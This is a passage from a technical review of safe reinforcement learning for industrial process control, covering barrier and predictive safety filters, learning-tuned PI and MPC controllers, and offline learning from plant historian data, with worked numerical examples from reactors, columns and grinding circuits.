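As a one-variable example, suppose that the set of temperatures within 5 K of 350 K is invariant. At 354 K, $\gamma_\Omega$ is 0.8 and the margin is 0.2. The next temperature may then be at most 355 K with $s=1$, 354.5 K with $s=0.5$ and 354.1 K with $s=0.1$.

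The same function can bring the plant back within its limits after a violation. At 356 K the margin is −0.2, and with $s = 0.5$ the filter limits the next temperature to at most 355.5 K. This recovery is guaranteed only within a larger set that is itself robustly invariant. The theory covers linear plants with convex limits.

Many valves affect the limited variable only through another lag. For example, a coolant valve changes the temperature of the jacket, which then changes the temperature of the reactor. The valve position appears in the second derivative of $h$, not the first, so the barrier condition in continuous time becomes

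$$\ddot h + (\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\,\dot h + \gamma_1\gamma_2\, h \ge 0$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are positive constants. Smaller values make the filter more cautious. The plant must also start with a small enough rate of approach to the limit, because no valve can stop a fast temperature rise instantly.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter avoids computing a large invariant set in advance. At every step it looks for a complete sequence of moves that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal and ends somewhere safe:

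$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|v_0-u_\pi\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,v_k),\;\; x_k\in\mathcal X,\;\; v_k\in\mathcal U,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal S$$

Here $\mathcal X$ contains the states within the limits, and $\mathcal S$ is a smaller invariant set, perhaps a region around a steady state in which a simple controller is known to work. The filter applies only $v_0$. At the next step, the remaining moves followed by one move of the simple controller form a valid plan. A solution at the first step therefore guarantees one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. The old plan also serves as a backup if the optimiser fails to finish in time.

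Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, used this design to keep a car on a track whatever the controller or driver requested. Rosenthal's supervisor for Column A does a looser check by simulating a proposed change before accepting it.

| Definition of "permitted" | What it needs | Work at each step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
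| Next state stays in an invariant set | Model, full state, disturbance bound, a precomputed set | One prediction and a membership test, plus a search if the proposal fails | Limits kept at every step; abrupt intervention at the boundary |
| Barrier margin shrinks slowly enough | Model, full state, disturbance bound, a valid barrier function | A small optimisation | Limits kept; can include recovery after a violation |
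| A predicted trajectory ends in a safe set | Model, full state, disturbance bound, a small final set | An MPC-sized optimisation | Limits kept as long as the first problem has a solution |

All three guarantees fail if the model error exceeds the allowed disturbance. A predictive filter with an uncertain model has to tighten its limits along the predicted trajectory, and the margins generally grow with the horizon.

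The predictive filter also weakens the case for a learned policy, because a plant with a good enough model and a fast enough computer to run an MPC-sized optimisation at every step could run MPC instead. Combining the filter with a learned policy makes most sense when the policy optimises something MPC handles badly, such as long-term economics with a detailed nonlinear model, while the filter uses a simpler model with generous error bounds.

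Some researchers try to remove the model from the filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the structure of a predictive filter but uses reinforcement learning to learn the parameters of its optimisation. In simulations that included the quadruple tank, the learned filter intervened less than the baselines and needed much less computation than conventional predictive filters. The paper gives a sufficient condition for lasting safety but leaves its extension to uncertain plants for future work. This limitation matters because uncertainty is the usual reason for avoiding a model.

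### An invariant set in training and in operation

Bo and colleagues used the reactor's invariant set twice. In training, every run started inside the set. The policy received a reward of 10,000 for each step that stayed inside and a penalty of 1,000 for a step that left, after which the simulator returned the reactor to its previous state. This let the policy retry from the same difficult state and avoided spending training time on states from which recovery was impossible.

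They trained 20 policies with PPO, for 10,000 runs of 200 steps each, and tested each policy from 10,000 starting points without any filter. On average, the policies left the set in 8.42% of test runs, compared with 34.30% for policies trained only on the physical limits. With five times as much training, the policies trained only on the physical limits still left it in 14.58% of runs. The invariant set therefore made training more efficient. But the rate for the 20 policies ranged from 0.02% to 13.90% with identical settings, so anyone training just one policy for a plant would be relying on luck.

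During operation, a safety supervisor module predicts the next state for each proposed action. If that state lies outside the set, the algorithm immediately retrains the policy and asks for a new action. After a maximum number of attempts, it takes a safe action from a backup table. With the supervisor, an average-quality policy stayed in the set in all 10,000 runs. Retraining also improved the policy, reducing its failure rate without the supervisor from 7.91% to 0.02%.

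Bo and colleagues prove that the reactor never leaves the set, but the proof allows unlimited retraining at each step. With disturbances included, one safety check took 0.2 seconds and one policy update about 2 seconds, so only two updates fit in the six-second control interval. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on the backup table, which must contain a safe action for every state where retraining fails. Retraining during operation also means the policy running the plant is no longer exactly the one engineers tested.

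With random disturbances, the supervisor solves a further optimisation to find the disturbance that would push the reactor furthest out of the robust set. With this check, all 10,000 runs stayed inside the set. When the supervisor checked only the undisturbed prediction, 28 runs (0.28%) left it. Each run represents 20 minutes of operation, so this rate would correspond to about one failure every five days.

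Adding economics to the reward produced less convincing results. The best steady state was at 354.98 K, 0.02 K below the limit, but the policies settled far from it. Bo and colleagues attribute this to the balance between profit and safety in the reward. A policy rewarded for profit alone scored 2.2% higher on the economic measure than one rewarded only for staying in the set. Another, which also had to keep the temperature between 348 and 352 K, scored 3.4% higher. An extra requirement should not raise the best achievable profit, so the differences between these policies probably reflect incomplete training as much as the objectives.

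### What a filter does to the policy behind it

If a policy trains without a filter and then operates with one, the filter may push the plant into states that the policy has never seen. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, therefore uses the same filter in training and in operation. Because the corrections are part of the training environment, the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger them. The filter searches for a safe action near the policy's proposed action with a fixed number of gradient steps, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. Both the safety check and the fallback are neural networks, so this design offers weaker guarantees than an exact invariant set.

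Training with a filter can also hide a bad policy, because a policy that constantly proposes dangerous actions has a perfect safety record as long as the filter corrects them all. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) calls this the filter-masking problem and recommends reporting violations before and after filtering, as well as testing with the filter off. Bo and colleagues' results show why this matters, since the same policy had a figure of 7.91% without the supervisor and zero with it. For a real plant, the test without the filter has to be run in simulation.

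Frequent corrections are a warning sign even if the plant never violates a limit. They mean that the filter, which does not account for product quality or energy use, is determining much of the control action. They also put the plant at risk if the filter's model drifts or a sensor fails.

Frequent corrections can wear out equipment too. According to Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, predictive filters that minimise only the immediate correction can cause chattering, in which the policy repeatedly pushes towards the limit and the filter pushes back. Chattering makes a robot's movements jerky, and in a plant it would make a control valve open and close continually. Their remedy is to minimise the corrections over several future steps.

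### Choosing the best permitted action

The closest permitted action is not necessarily a good one. Distance in valve positions says nothing about the effect on the products, as the column example showed. An alternative is to search the permitted actions for the one with the highest predicted value:

$$u = \arg\max_{v\,\in\,\mathcal U\,\cap\,\mathcal P(x)} Q(x,v)$$

where $Q$ is the learned estimate of future reward. The difficulty is that $Q$ is a neural network with many local peaks, so a simple search may stop at a poor one.

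*CAQL* (2019) solves this exactly for networks built from ReLU units, which output either their weighted input $a$ or zero, whichever is larger. If $a$ always lies between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$, four linear inequalities and one binary variable $\delta$ reproduce the unit's output $z$:

$$z \ge a,\qquad z \ge 0,\qquad z \le a - L(1-\delta),\qquad z \le U\delta$$

When $\delta=1$, the unit is on and $z=a$; when $\delta=0$, it is off and $z=0$. The network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, to which an engineer can add any linear limit. A solver then finds the best permitted action or proves that none exists. In benchmarks, exact optimisation generally beat two approximate searches, and it was often more robust than other leading methods when the limits on actions were tight. Burtea and Tsay proposed this kind of constrained action selection for process systems.

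The drawback is computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. Two layers of 64 units need 128 of them, which may be acceptable in a plant with a control interval of a minute. Also, only the optimisation is exact. A limit on a valve position is certain to hold, but a limit on a temperature still depends on a model that predicts the temperature. The chosen action is best only according to the learned $Q$, and an optimiser tends to choose actions whose value $Q$ overestimates. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a 2025 study of a polymerisation reactor, likewise corrects the actions of a trained policy, in this case one learned from historical data.

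Safety can also be built into the value function. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2023) designs the objective so that the value function also acts as a combined Lyapunov and barrier function. A controller that follows this function should bring the plant to its target and keep it out of the unsafe region without a separate filter. Neural networks approximate the function, and one of them learns the barrier from operating data labelled safe or unsafe. The theory includes the networks' generalisation error, and the method controlled a chemical process in an example. Data labelled unsafe may be hard to obtain, because a well-run plant has few records of unsafe operation.

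### Filters on physical equipment

Most of these methods have run only in simulation, but Wabersich and colleagues tested their set-based barrier filter on an electric motor drive. The motor's controller acts every 150 microseconds, and the filter took at most 28 microseconds. Controllers in process plants act thousands of times less often, so computing time would not be an obstacle. The model would be harder to transfer, because a linear model with few states describes a motor's currents well, while a reactor or a column is nonlinear, has many states and changes as it ages. For sets too complex to evaluate in time, Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

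In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (July 2026) reported a test in which the policy also trained on the hardware, a nonlinear laboratory rig. They used MPC calculations in advance to find every combination of state and action from which the limits can still be met. During training and operation, a filter moved each proposed action into this set. The policy explored successfully and converged.

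The rig has one degree of freedom, so the test does not address cross-coupling. Larger plants would also need much larger sets. With 50 grid points per variable, a plant with two states and one input has 125,000 combinations to check. The quadruple tank, with four levels and two pumps, has more than 15 billion. More compact descriptions of the set can reduce this number, but they are harder to find for nonlinear plants.

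### Limits kept while hidden states diverge

A filter can also create a danger. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* that a barrier filter can enforce its limit perfectly while other variables inside the plant grow without bound, even though the plant would have been stable without the filter.

A plant with two variables is enough to produce the effect. Let $y$ be the margin to a limit, which must not become negative, and let $\eta$ be an internal variable that the filter does not check:

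$$\dot y = u, \qquad \dot\eta = \eta + y$$

Without control, $\eta$ is unstable. The policy $u = -4y-6\eta$ stabilises both variables. Starting from $y=0$ and $\eta=0.1$, it brings $\eta$ back by taking $y$ below zero for a while. But the barrier condition is $u \ge -\gamma y$, so the filter prevents $y$ from decreasing when $y=0$. The margin stays at exactly zero and the constraint is never violated, while $\eta$ grows as $0.1e^t$. After five time constants, $\eta$ is nearly 15, about 150 times its starting value.

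A non-minimum-phase plant fails in the same way when a controller holds its outputs exactly on target. A filter is less strict than such a controller because it allows the margin to be positive. Choi and colleagues therefore treat the slack in the barrier condition as a non-negative input to the internal dynamics. Their new minimum-phase condition requires that some such input can stabilise them.

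Internal dynamics that settle on their own meet the condition, since an input of zero is enough. The example does not meet it, because a non-negative $y$ can only push $\eta$ upwards, and nothing can bring $\eta$ down once it is positive. An unstable internal oscillation can meet the condition, because well-timed pushes in one direction can damp a swing, but the policy and the filter must supply those pushes.

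The condition alone does not guarantee bounded behaviour. One of the theorems also requires the barrier constants to be large enough for the margin to shrink fast enough. This conflicts with the usual advice to choose small constants so that the filter intervenes early and gently. Smaller constants make the filter more cautious about the measured limit, but they may make the hidden variables less safe.

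A filter can stop the plant from reaching its setpoint even when every variable stays bounded. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that barrier filters can introduce new steady states, endless cycles and unbounded growth. The plant may settle on a limit where the policy's action and the filter's correction balance, even though the setpoint is reachable. Chen and colleagues tune the policy and the filter together on simulated trajectories, keeping the unfiltered controller stable throughout. This removed some of the unwanted steady states in obstacle-avoidance tests. The method covers linear plants with linear controllers, not neural network policies. *MPC as a Copilot*, a 2026 paper on predictive filters, instead makes stability part of the filter's guarantee.

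The quadruple tank could fail this way at the valve setting with a positive zero. If both lower levels reach their minimum and a filter holds them exactly there, neither pump can be used to correct the growing deviations in the upper tanks. Choi and colleagues analyse one barrier at a time, so their conditions do not directly cover this case. An invariant set or predictive filter that includes limits on all four levels would avoid this failure by acting before both lower levels reached their limits, but it would need a sensor or a reliable estimate for each upper tank.

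## Learning inside a conventional controller

Safety filters correct a policy that controls the valves directly. Engineers can also let a conventional controller operate the valves and have the policy choose only some of the controller's settings, such as the gains of PI loops. Training then needs less data, and engineers can compare the policy's choices with their own. However, the policy can perform no better than the controller would with its best settings. How well the process is protected also depends on the controller, and many conventional controllers have no explicit limits on temperature or composition.

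The table lists five such designs, roughly in order of how much they leave to the policy.

| Design | Policy reads | Policy sets | Limits the conventional part enforces | Limits it does not enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning PI loops | Setpoints, sometimes recent measurements | Gains and integral times | Valve ranges, bounds on the gains | Temperature, level and composition |
| Optimising a recipe | State at the start of each phase | Ramp rates, setpoints, switching points, gains | Order of phases, permitted settings | Limits crossed during a phase |
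| Choosing setpoints | Measurements from the whole plant | Small setpoint changes | Valve ranges, protective loops, interlocks | Variables that no loop controls |
| Network copied from linear MPC | State | Valve positions | At first, all the limits in the MPC, for the linear model | After training, everything except valve ranges |
| Learned parameters inside MPC | State or recent history | Cost weights, model parameters | All limits in the optimisation, for the model's predictions | Violations caused by model error |

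### Tuning PI loops

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, put a PID controller inside the policy. Their simulated reactor turns A into B, and then B into an unwanted product C. One loop controls the concentration of B through the coolant temperature, and another controls the liquid volume through the feed flow. Every 12.5 seconds, a small network reads the last three values of the measurements and setpoints and outputs new tuning parameters for both loops. Each loop then calculates a change in its manipulated variable:

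$$\Delta u = K_c\left(\Delta e + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau_I}\,e + \tau_D\,\frac{\Delta^2 e}{\Delta t}\right)$$

Here $\Delta e$ is the change in the error since the last step, and $\Delta^2 e$ is the change in $\Delta e$. The formula gives the change in valve position rather than the position itself, so a new gain does not rescale the accumulated integral and jolt the valve.

The built-in controller made learning easier. Training started from a higher reward than with a plain network and took about ten minutes on a laptop. The network needed only 16 units per layer, compared with 128 for the plain network.

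Training used setpoints for B between 0.1 and 0.8 mol/m³. In the first test, the setpoint started at 0.075, just below this range, then moved to 0.45 and 0.75. The total reward was −1.33 with learned tuning, −1.77 for a PID controller with fixed tuning and −2.08 for the plain network. Bloor and colleagues call the advantage over fixed tuning marginal and suggest that the fixed controller may have been over-tuned.

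A harder test used a setpoint of 0.88, near the highest concentration the reactor can reach. With coolant above about 390 K, the second reaction consumes B so quickly that extra heating stops raising the concentration of B and then starts to lower it. Both PID-based controllers kept a large positive gain and became unstable, with rewards of −4.04 for learned tuning and −6.81 for fixed tuning. After retraining on setpoints that included this region, the network reduced the gain and scored −2.07. The PID structure therefore gave no reliable protection outside the training range, because feedback corrects an error only if it acts in the right direction.

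Integral action did help with an unmeasured change in feed concentration. At a concentration between those used in training, the learned tuning scored −1.38 and the plain network −1.76. The comparison did not include a fixed PID controller, so it does not show how much the learning contributed.

None of these tests involved strong coupling, because the relative gain of each loop is 0.9997. The reward included only tracking and control effort, with no limit on the reactor temperature.

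Changing the gains during operation creates a further risk, because switching between two stable settings can be unstable. Consider a tank whose level $y$, measured from its setpoint, rises at a rate equal to the net inflow. Under PI control,

$$\ddot y + K_c\,\dot y + \frac{K_c}{\tau_I}\,y = 0$$

Let $K_c$ be 0.1. Any oscillation dies away if $K_c/\tau_I$ is held constant at either 1 or 4. But if the policy sets this ratio to 1 whenever the level is moving away from the setpoint and to 4 whenever it is returning, the level crosses the setpoint about 78% faster each time than at the previous crossing, and the oscillation grows until the tank overflows or runs dry. Bounds on the gains do not rule out this exact pattern, although training would discourage it.

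### A stability check for coupled loops

van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig (2025), in *Reinforcement learning based automatic tuning of PID controllers*, avoid this problem by keeping the tuning constant throughout each setpoint change. They simulated an ore-grinding circuit, using a model checked against industrial data. A mill grinds the ore with water and steel balls, and the slurry flows into a tank called a sump. A pump then sends it to a cyclone, which separates the fine product from coarse particles that return to the mill. Three PI loops control particle size through the cyclone feed, sump volume through added water, and mill filling through the ore feed.

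These loops interact. A higher cyclone feed produces a finer product but drains the sump, and the water that refills the sump changes the particle size again. van Niekerk and colleagues report that the RGA indicated swapping the inputs of the first two loops, but they kept the existing pairing because it copes better with changes in the ore. However, their published linear model gives the existing pairing a steady-state relative gain of about 0.64, which supports their choice.

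The policy reads the setpoint change and chooses six numbers, a gain and an integral time for each loop. To find a safe range for them, the study used the structured singular value $\mu$, a standard tool for testing whether a control system stays stable when parts of it are uncertain:

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \det(I-M\Delta)=0\}}$$

The diagonal matrix $\Delta$ contains the scaled changes in the uncertain parameters, and $M$ describes the rest of the system at one frequency. The minimum is the size of the smallest change that brings the system to the edge of instability. If $\mu$ is below 1 at every frequency, no change within the assumed range can destabilise the system.

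The analysis treated the six tuning parameters as uncertain and the plant as fixed, the reverse of usual engineering practice. It allowed each parameter to rise or fall by a factor of about 2.5 from its starting value, in any combination. This test is much stronger than checking each loop separately, because it includes the interactions between all three loops.

But the range extends to the edge of instability for one linear model, so it leaves no guaranteed margin for harder ore or a worn mill. The learned gain of the sump loop was about 85, close to its upper bound of 86.3. The loop was not necessarily about to become unstable, since the worst case also depends on the other five parameters, but the plant and the tuning need to be checked together before anyone relies on the range in another operating regime. The analysis also ignores limits on the measured variables, so a stable loop could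 still let the sump overflow.

Training used 10,000 simulated setpoint changes on linear models and 500 on the nonlinear model. The reward heavily penalised changes in the sump water, because aggressive level control disturbs the particle size. Compared with a standard set of tuning rules, the learned tuning reduced the squared tracking error by 43.5% for particle size and 29.1% for mill filling. It also reduced the effects of coupling, cutting the disturbances that each setpoint change caused in the other variables by 32% to 54%. The tests included a 10% drop in ore hardness.

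Reinforcement learning may have been an inefficient way to get this result. The best settings hardly changed between operating points, with the first gain staying between 21.46 and 21.57, so the policy was effectively one fixed set of six numbers. Learning on the nonlinear model levelled off after about 300 trials, which would take at least 50 days on a real circuit. The study leaves a comparison with more data-efficient methods, such as Bayesian optimisation, to future work.

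### Optimising an operating recipe

When the policy sets a batch recipe, it chooses setpoints and timing as well as gains. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* applies this approach to a simulated polymerisation reactor whose three inputs are the feed and the temperatures of two cooling-water streams. The recipe has three phases and 14 parameters. Two parameters set how fast the feed ramps up, three set the reactor temperature, six tune the temperature controller, and the other three cap the feed or determine when a phase ends.

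At the start of each phase, the policy reads the reactor's state and sets the parameters for that phase. It therefore makes 14 choices per batch, whereas the study's MPC benchmark acts every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour. Training converged within 40,000 steps, most of which set a parameter without advancing the simulation.

For comparison, the study trained 288 policies to set the three inputs directly. Only 58 finished each of the 50 test batches within five hours, and the best one violated a limit in 1.54% of the states it visited. The best recipe policy for each of three reward designs had no violations in 50 batches. All three finished over an hour sooner, on average, than a recipe with hand-chosen parameters. MPC with an exact model was still faster, and the gap gives some idea of the performance lost by keeping the recipe.

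An engineer can read the 14 numbers before a batch and reject a strange temperature setpoint or ramp rate. However, the recipe does not guarantee that the reactor stays within its limits, because the training reward only penalises violations and the permitted parameter ranges rely on expert judgement. Fifty batches without a violation show, with 99% confidence, only that at least about 91% of batches would stay within the limits. If cooling weakens during a phase, the policy cannot respond until the next phase starts, so until then only the PI loops and the plant's protective systems can respond.

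Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, consider a fixed PID structure too restrictive for batch plants, partly because derivative action amplifies measurement noise. They use iterative learning control, which improves each batch using the errors of earlier ones, to guide the policy during training. In operation, they combine the two in a weighted mixture and gradually shift the weight to the policy. Any protection the conventional controller provides must then fade as its weight falls, unless a safety filter or similar check replaces it.

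### Choosing setpoints above existing loops

A supervisory policy changes the setpoints of existing loops and leaves their tuning alone. This can make a coupled plant easier to explore. If the loops hold their setpoints, raising one setpoint eventually raises its controlled variable by the same amount, even in a direction where the plant responds weakly to its valves. The loops have to move the valves further in such a direction, so on the distillation column, small random changes in the purity setpoints can cause large changes in reflux and boilup. The policy also has to wait for slow loops to settle before it can observe the full effect of a setpoint change.

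*Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) tests a supervisory policy on a simulated offshore gas platform. A membrane separates carbon dioxide from natural gas, and several groups of compressors export the treated gas or inject gas back underground. The groups share pipework, so a change in one alters the pressures in the others. The policy reads 28 variables and makes small changes to one flow target and four pressure setpoints. The PI loops, the safety logic and the anti-surge loops stay in place. The anti-surge loops recycle gas to stop the flow through a compressor from reversing.

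After gas production suddenly rose by 20 kg/s, the policy reduced the total tracking error by about 54% compared with fixed setpoints. It came within 4% to 5% of a nonlinear MPC benchmark, used 57% less control effort by a squared measure, and needed about one fifty-fifth of the computing time. The benchmark was modest because it compared only 16 randomly generated sequences of moves at each update.

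The policy also exceeded the compressors' temperature limits more often than MPC or leaving the setpoints alone. It had 80% to 90% more violations than MPC, and their total size was about 40% greater. No PI loop controls the discharge temperatures, so the only protection before the final interlocks was a penalty in the reward. Torraca Neto and colleagues attribute the violations to the soft penalties, but their MPC used the same objective, so the penalties cannot explain the whole difference. The policy's abrupt first moves probably account for much of it. The test may also have been outside the training range, because the policy takes elapsed time as an input and training runs lasted 300 seconds, while the production increase came at 400 seconds.

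A policy can also learn what a loop should hold constant. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, it learns a function $f$ of the measurements $y$ for a stirred-tank reactor, and a PI controller then keeps

$$c = u - f(y)$$

at zero, where $u$ is the valve opening. The aim is for the reactor to stay near its economic optimum during disturbances without recalculating a setpoint. Under rapid disturbances, the average reward was −0.84, compared with −0.90 for an existing method of the same type and −3.23 for an optimiser that updates a steady-state setpoint. Most of the gain over the optimiser therefore comes from the control structure, not from reinforcement learning. The PI controller provides little protection in this design, because it simply makes the valve follow the learned function.

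### Starting from a network that reproduces linear MPC

Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, give the policy direct control of the plant but start it from a working controller. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits, the MPC solution is a piecewise linear function of the state. The states divide into regions according to which limits are active, and each region $i$ has its own formula, $u = K_i x + r_i$. An engineer can calculate all the regions and formulas in advance.

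An earlier paper, *YANNs* (2025), proves that a neural network can reproduce such a function exactly, without training. The first layers identify the region. The later layers calculate every formula and switch off all but one of them using ReLU units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u_i - M(1-\delta_i)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-u_i - M(1-\delta_i)\big)$$

where $u_i$ is the result of formula $i$, $\delta_i$ is 1 in its own region and 0 elsewhere, and $M$ is larger than any possible action. The expression equals $u_i$ in the right region and zero in the others.

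To let the policy improve on linear MPC, Braniff and Tian add a small trainable network $n_i$ to each formula:

$$u = K_i x + r_i + n_i(x)$$

The initial weights of each added network come in opposite pairs that cancel, so its output is zero at first. The critic starts from the exact value function of a linear control problem. Training uses DDPG without the usual random exploration, so the policy can learn only from states and actions close to its current behaviour.

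The method was tested on a simulated reactor modelled on a real accident. Above 480 K, a second reaction becomes fast enough to cause thermal runaway. The only manipulated variable is the rate of heat transfer to the coolant. In 50 training runs, the policy never exceeded 480 K, while two ordinary DDPG policies exceeded it once and nine times, respectively. Its average cost in ten tests was 92.2, compared with 664 and 604 for the DDPG policies.

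Nearly all of this advantage came from the copied MPC, which already had an average cost of 94.3 before any training. Learning reduced that by only 2%. The cost rose slightly in four of the ten tests, and Braniff and Tian say that improvement is not guaranteed. Learning helped more on a simulated pendulum, where it cut the average cost from 271 to 26, but two of the ten tests accounted for almost all of the reduction.

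The guarantees of linear MPC apply only to the initial network and the linear model. As the added networks change, only the penalty for violations keeps the temperature below its limit. The formulas of neighbouring regions initially give the same output at their shared boundary, but separate training can make the outputs differ, so the valve may jump when the state crosses the boundary. The approach may also be hard to scale to a plant with many coupled variables. The reactor needed only seven regions, with an MPC horizon of two steps, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of limits.

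### Learning the cost or model inside MPC

In the last design, MPC still chooses every move and reinforcement learning adjusts its objective or model. Gros and Zanon (2020), in *Data-Driven Economic NMPC Using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can produce the best possible policy even if the model is wrong. The idea is to change the cost to compensate for the model's errors. Let $V^*(x)$ be the lowest expected future cost on the real plant, and $Q^*(x,u)$ the same quantity if the first action is $u$. For an inaccurate model $\hat f$, define a new cost for each step:

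$$\hat\ell(x,u) = Q^*(x,u) - \gamma\, V^*\big(\hat f(x,u)\big)$$

If MPC uses this cost, with $V^*$ as the cost of the final state, most terms cancel along the predicted trajectory and the total is

$$Q^*(x_0,u_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big[Q^*(x_k,u_k)-V^*(x_k)\big]$$

Each bracketed term is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. Minimising the total therefore selects the best first action for the real plant, even though the predictions are wrong.

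In practice nobody knows $Q^*$, and finding it would already solve the control problem. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a limited set of weights and model parameters to approximate the right cost. In a related approach, *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) represents MPC's learned value function with a Gaussian process.

*Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) describes how to train a network that sets these parameters. The network reads the current state and outputs parameters $\theta$, and the MPC solver then calculates its first move $u_0^*$. By the chain rule, a change in the network's weights $\phi$ affects this move as

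$$\frac{\partial u_0^*}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial u_0^*}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \phi}$$

The solver supplies the first factor, so the learning algorithm can adjust the network to favour moves that earn more reward. But if a valve is at its limit, small changes in the cost weights may not change the move, and the algorithm then learns nothing from that step.

As in ordinary MPC, engineers can change a limit without retraining, although the learned weights may no longer be the best. But correcting the cost does not correct the predictions used to check the limits, so the plant can still exceed a limit that the optimisation met. The safety margin on a limit (the backoff) could also be learned, but it would be only as reliable as the training. Zanon and Gros later combined reinforcement learning with robust MPC, which allows for a stated range of model errors.

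Exploration can also break the limits. In the GPU method, the policy adds random variation to the move after the solver has calculated it. If the solver has placed the temperature at its limit, a random change in the coolant can push the temperature over. Varying the weights in the objective function before the optimisation would avoid this, provided that the limits stay fixed. The controller also still has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step, so this design gives up the main computing advantage of a learned policy.

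A network that keeps changing the MPC parameters creates a second feedback loop, as it would if it kept changing PI gains. The plant's state affects the parameters, which affect the next move and therefore the state. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026) analyses this loop for a network that reads a window of past measurements. From how quickly disturbances die away in the MPC loop with constant parameters, and how strongly the network reacts to changes in its inputs, it derives a small-gain condition under which disturbances shrink as they pass around the combined loop. To meet this condition, the MPC loop must be stable with constant parameters and the network must react weakly enough to the plant, which limits how sharply it can adjust the controller when operating conditions change.

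## Learning from plant records without experiments

The methods so far train a policy in a simulator or, occasionally, on the equipment itself. Offline reinforcement learning uses only records of past operation. Most plants keep these in a historian, a database of measurements and valve positions that often goes back years. An engineer converts the records into transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, each containing the state, the operator's or controller's action, the reward calculated from the measurements, and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recorded actions, which may be one or more PI loops, operators or both. *DeepThermal*, by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, applies offline reinforcement learning to combustion in thermal power stations.

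Training on records cannot damage the plant, but the learner cannot test actions. According to *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022), the learner can combine parts of different recorded operations into a better one, but it cannot learn operations that never took place. In that study's simulation, a policy trained offline controlled the purity of a column's top product less well than one trained online.

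### Much data, little variety

Because controllers hold variables steady, a year of records at one setpoint may contain little except noise and small corrections. Park, Shim and Lee point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* that models fitted to such data can therefore be biased, which also affects MPC.

Start-ups and changes of product grade cover a wider range of conditions, and operators differ in how they handle them. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) therefore builds a test from 100 simulated start-ups of a polymerisation reactor. Each lasts 100 hours and is recorded every half hour, which gives 20,000 records. One PI loop adjusts the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction, to control the polymer concentration, and a separate PI loop adjusts the coolant to control the temperature. Although the gains differ randomly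 from run to run, the coolant temperature stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K in all 100 runs, a span of less than 4% of the permitted range of 280 to 400 K.

The recorded actions also depend on the measurements, which makes it hard to tell what effect the actions had. Suppose a temperature error $e$ becomes $e' = 0.9e + 0.2u$ one step later, where $u$ is the change in coolant temperature, and the controller always applied $u = -2e$. Every record then satisfies $e' = 0.5e$. This is equally consistent with the true plant, a plant in which the coolant has no effect, and one in which its effect is reversed ($e' = 0.1e - 0.2u$). Adding records from a second controller with $u = -e$ would identify the true plant, because only the true equation matches both sets. The simulated start-ups use random gains, so their records are more informative than those of a plant that has used the same tuning for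 years.

Cross-coupling adds to the difficulty because controllers move several inputs together. When throughput rises, a distillation column's controllers raise both reflux and boilup. Such records contain no evidence about raising reflux alone, which on the column in the earlier sections changes the top composition about 60 times as much as raising both. The same problem arises in Durkin and colleagues' second test, a paper machine, where a single error signal, the deviation in the paper's weight per square metre, drives both pulp flow and machine speed.

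### Why untried actions look good

Q-learning trains a critic by moving each estimate of future reward, $Q(s,a)$, towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum covers every possible next action, including those that never appear in the records. The critic has to extrapolate values for those actions, so some of its estimates will be too high, and the maximum selects them.

Suppose ten untried coolant settings each have a true value of 100, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 115 on average. The next update passes this excess on to the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and new errors at every step, the overestimate grows to about 139, so a state worth 100 appears to be worth 239. In online learning, the policy would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward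 and correct the estimate. Offline learning can't test the action, so this error, called extrapolation error, goes uncorrected.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed conservative Q-learning in 2020 to counter it. The method adds a term to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

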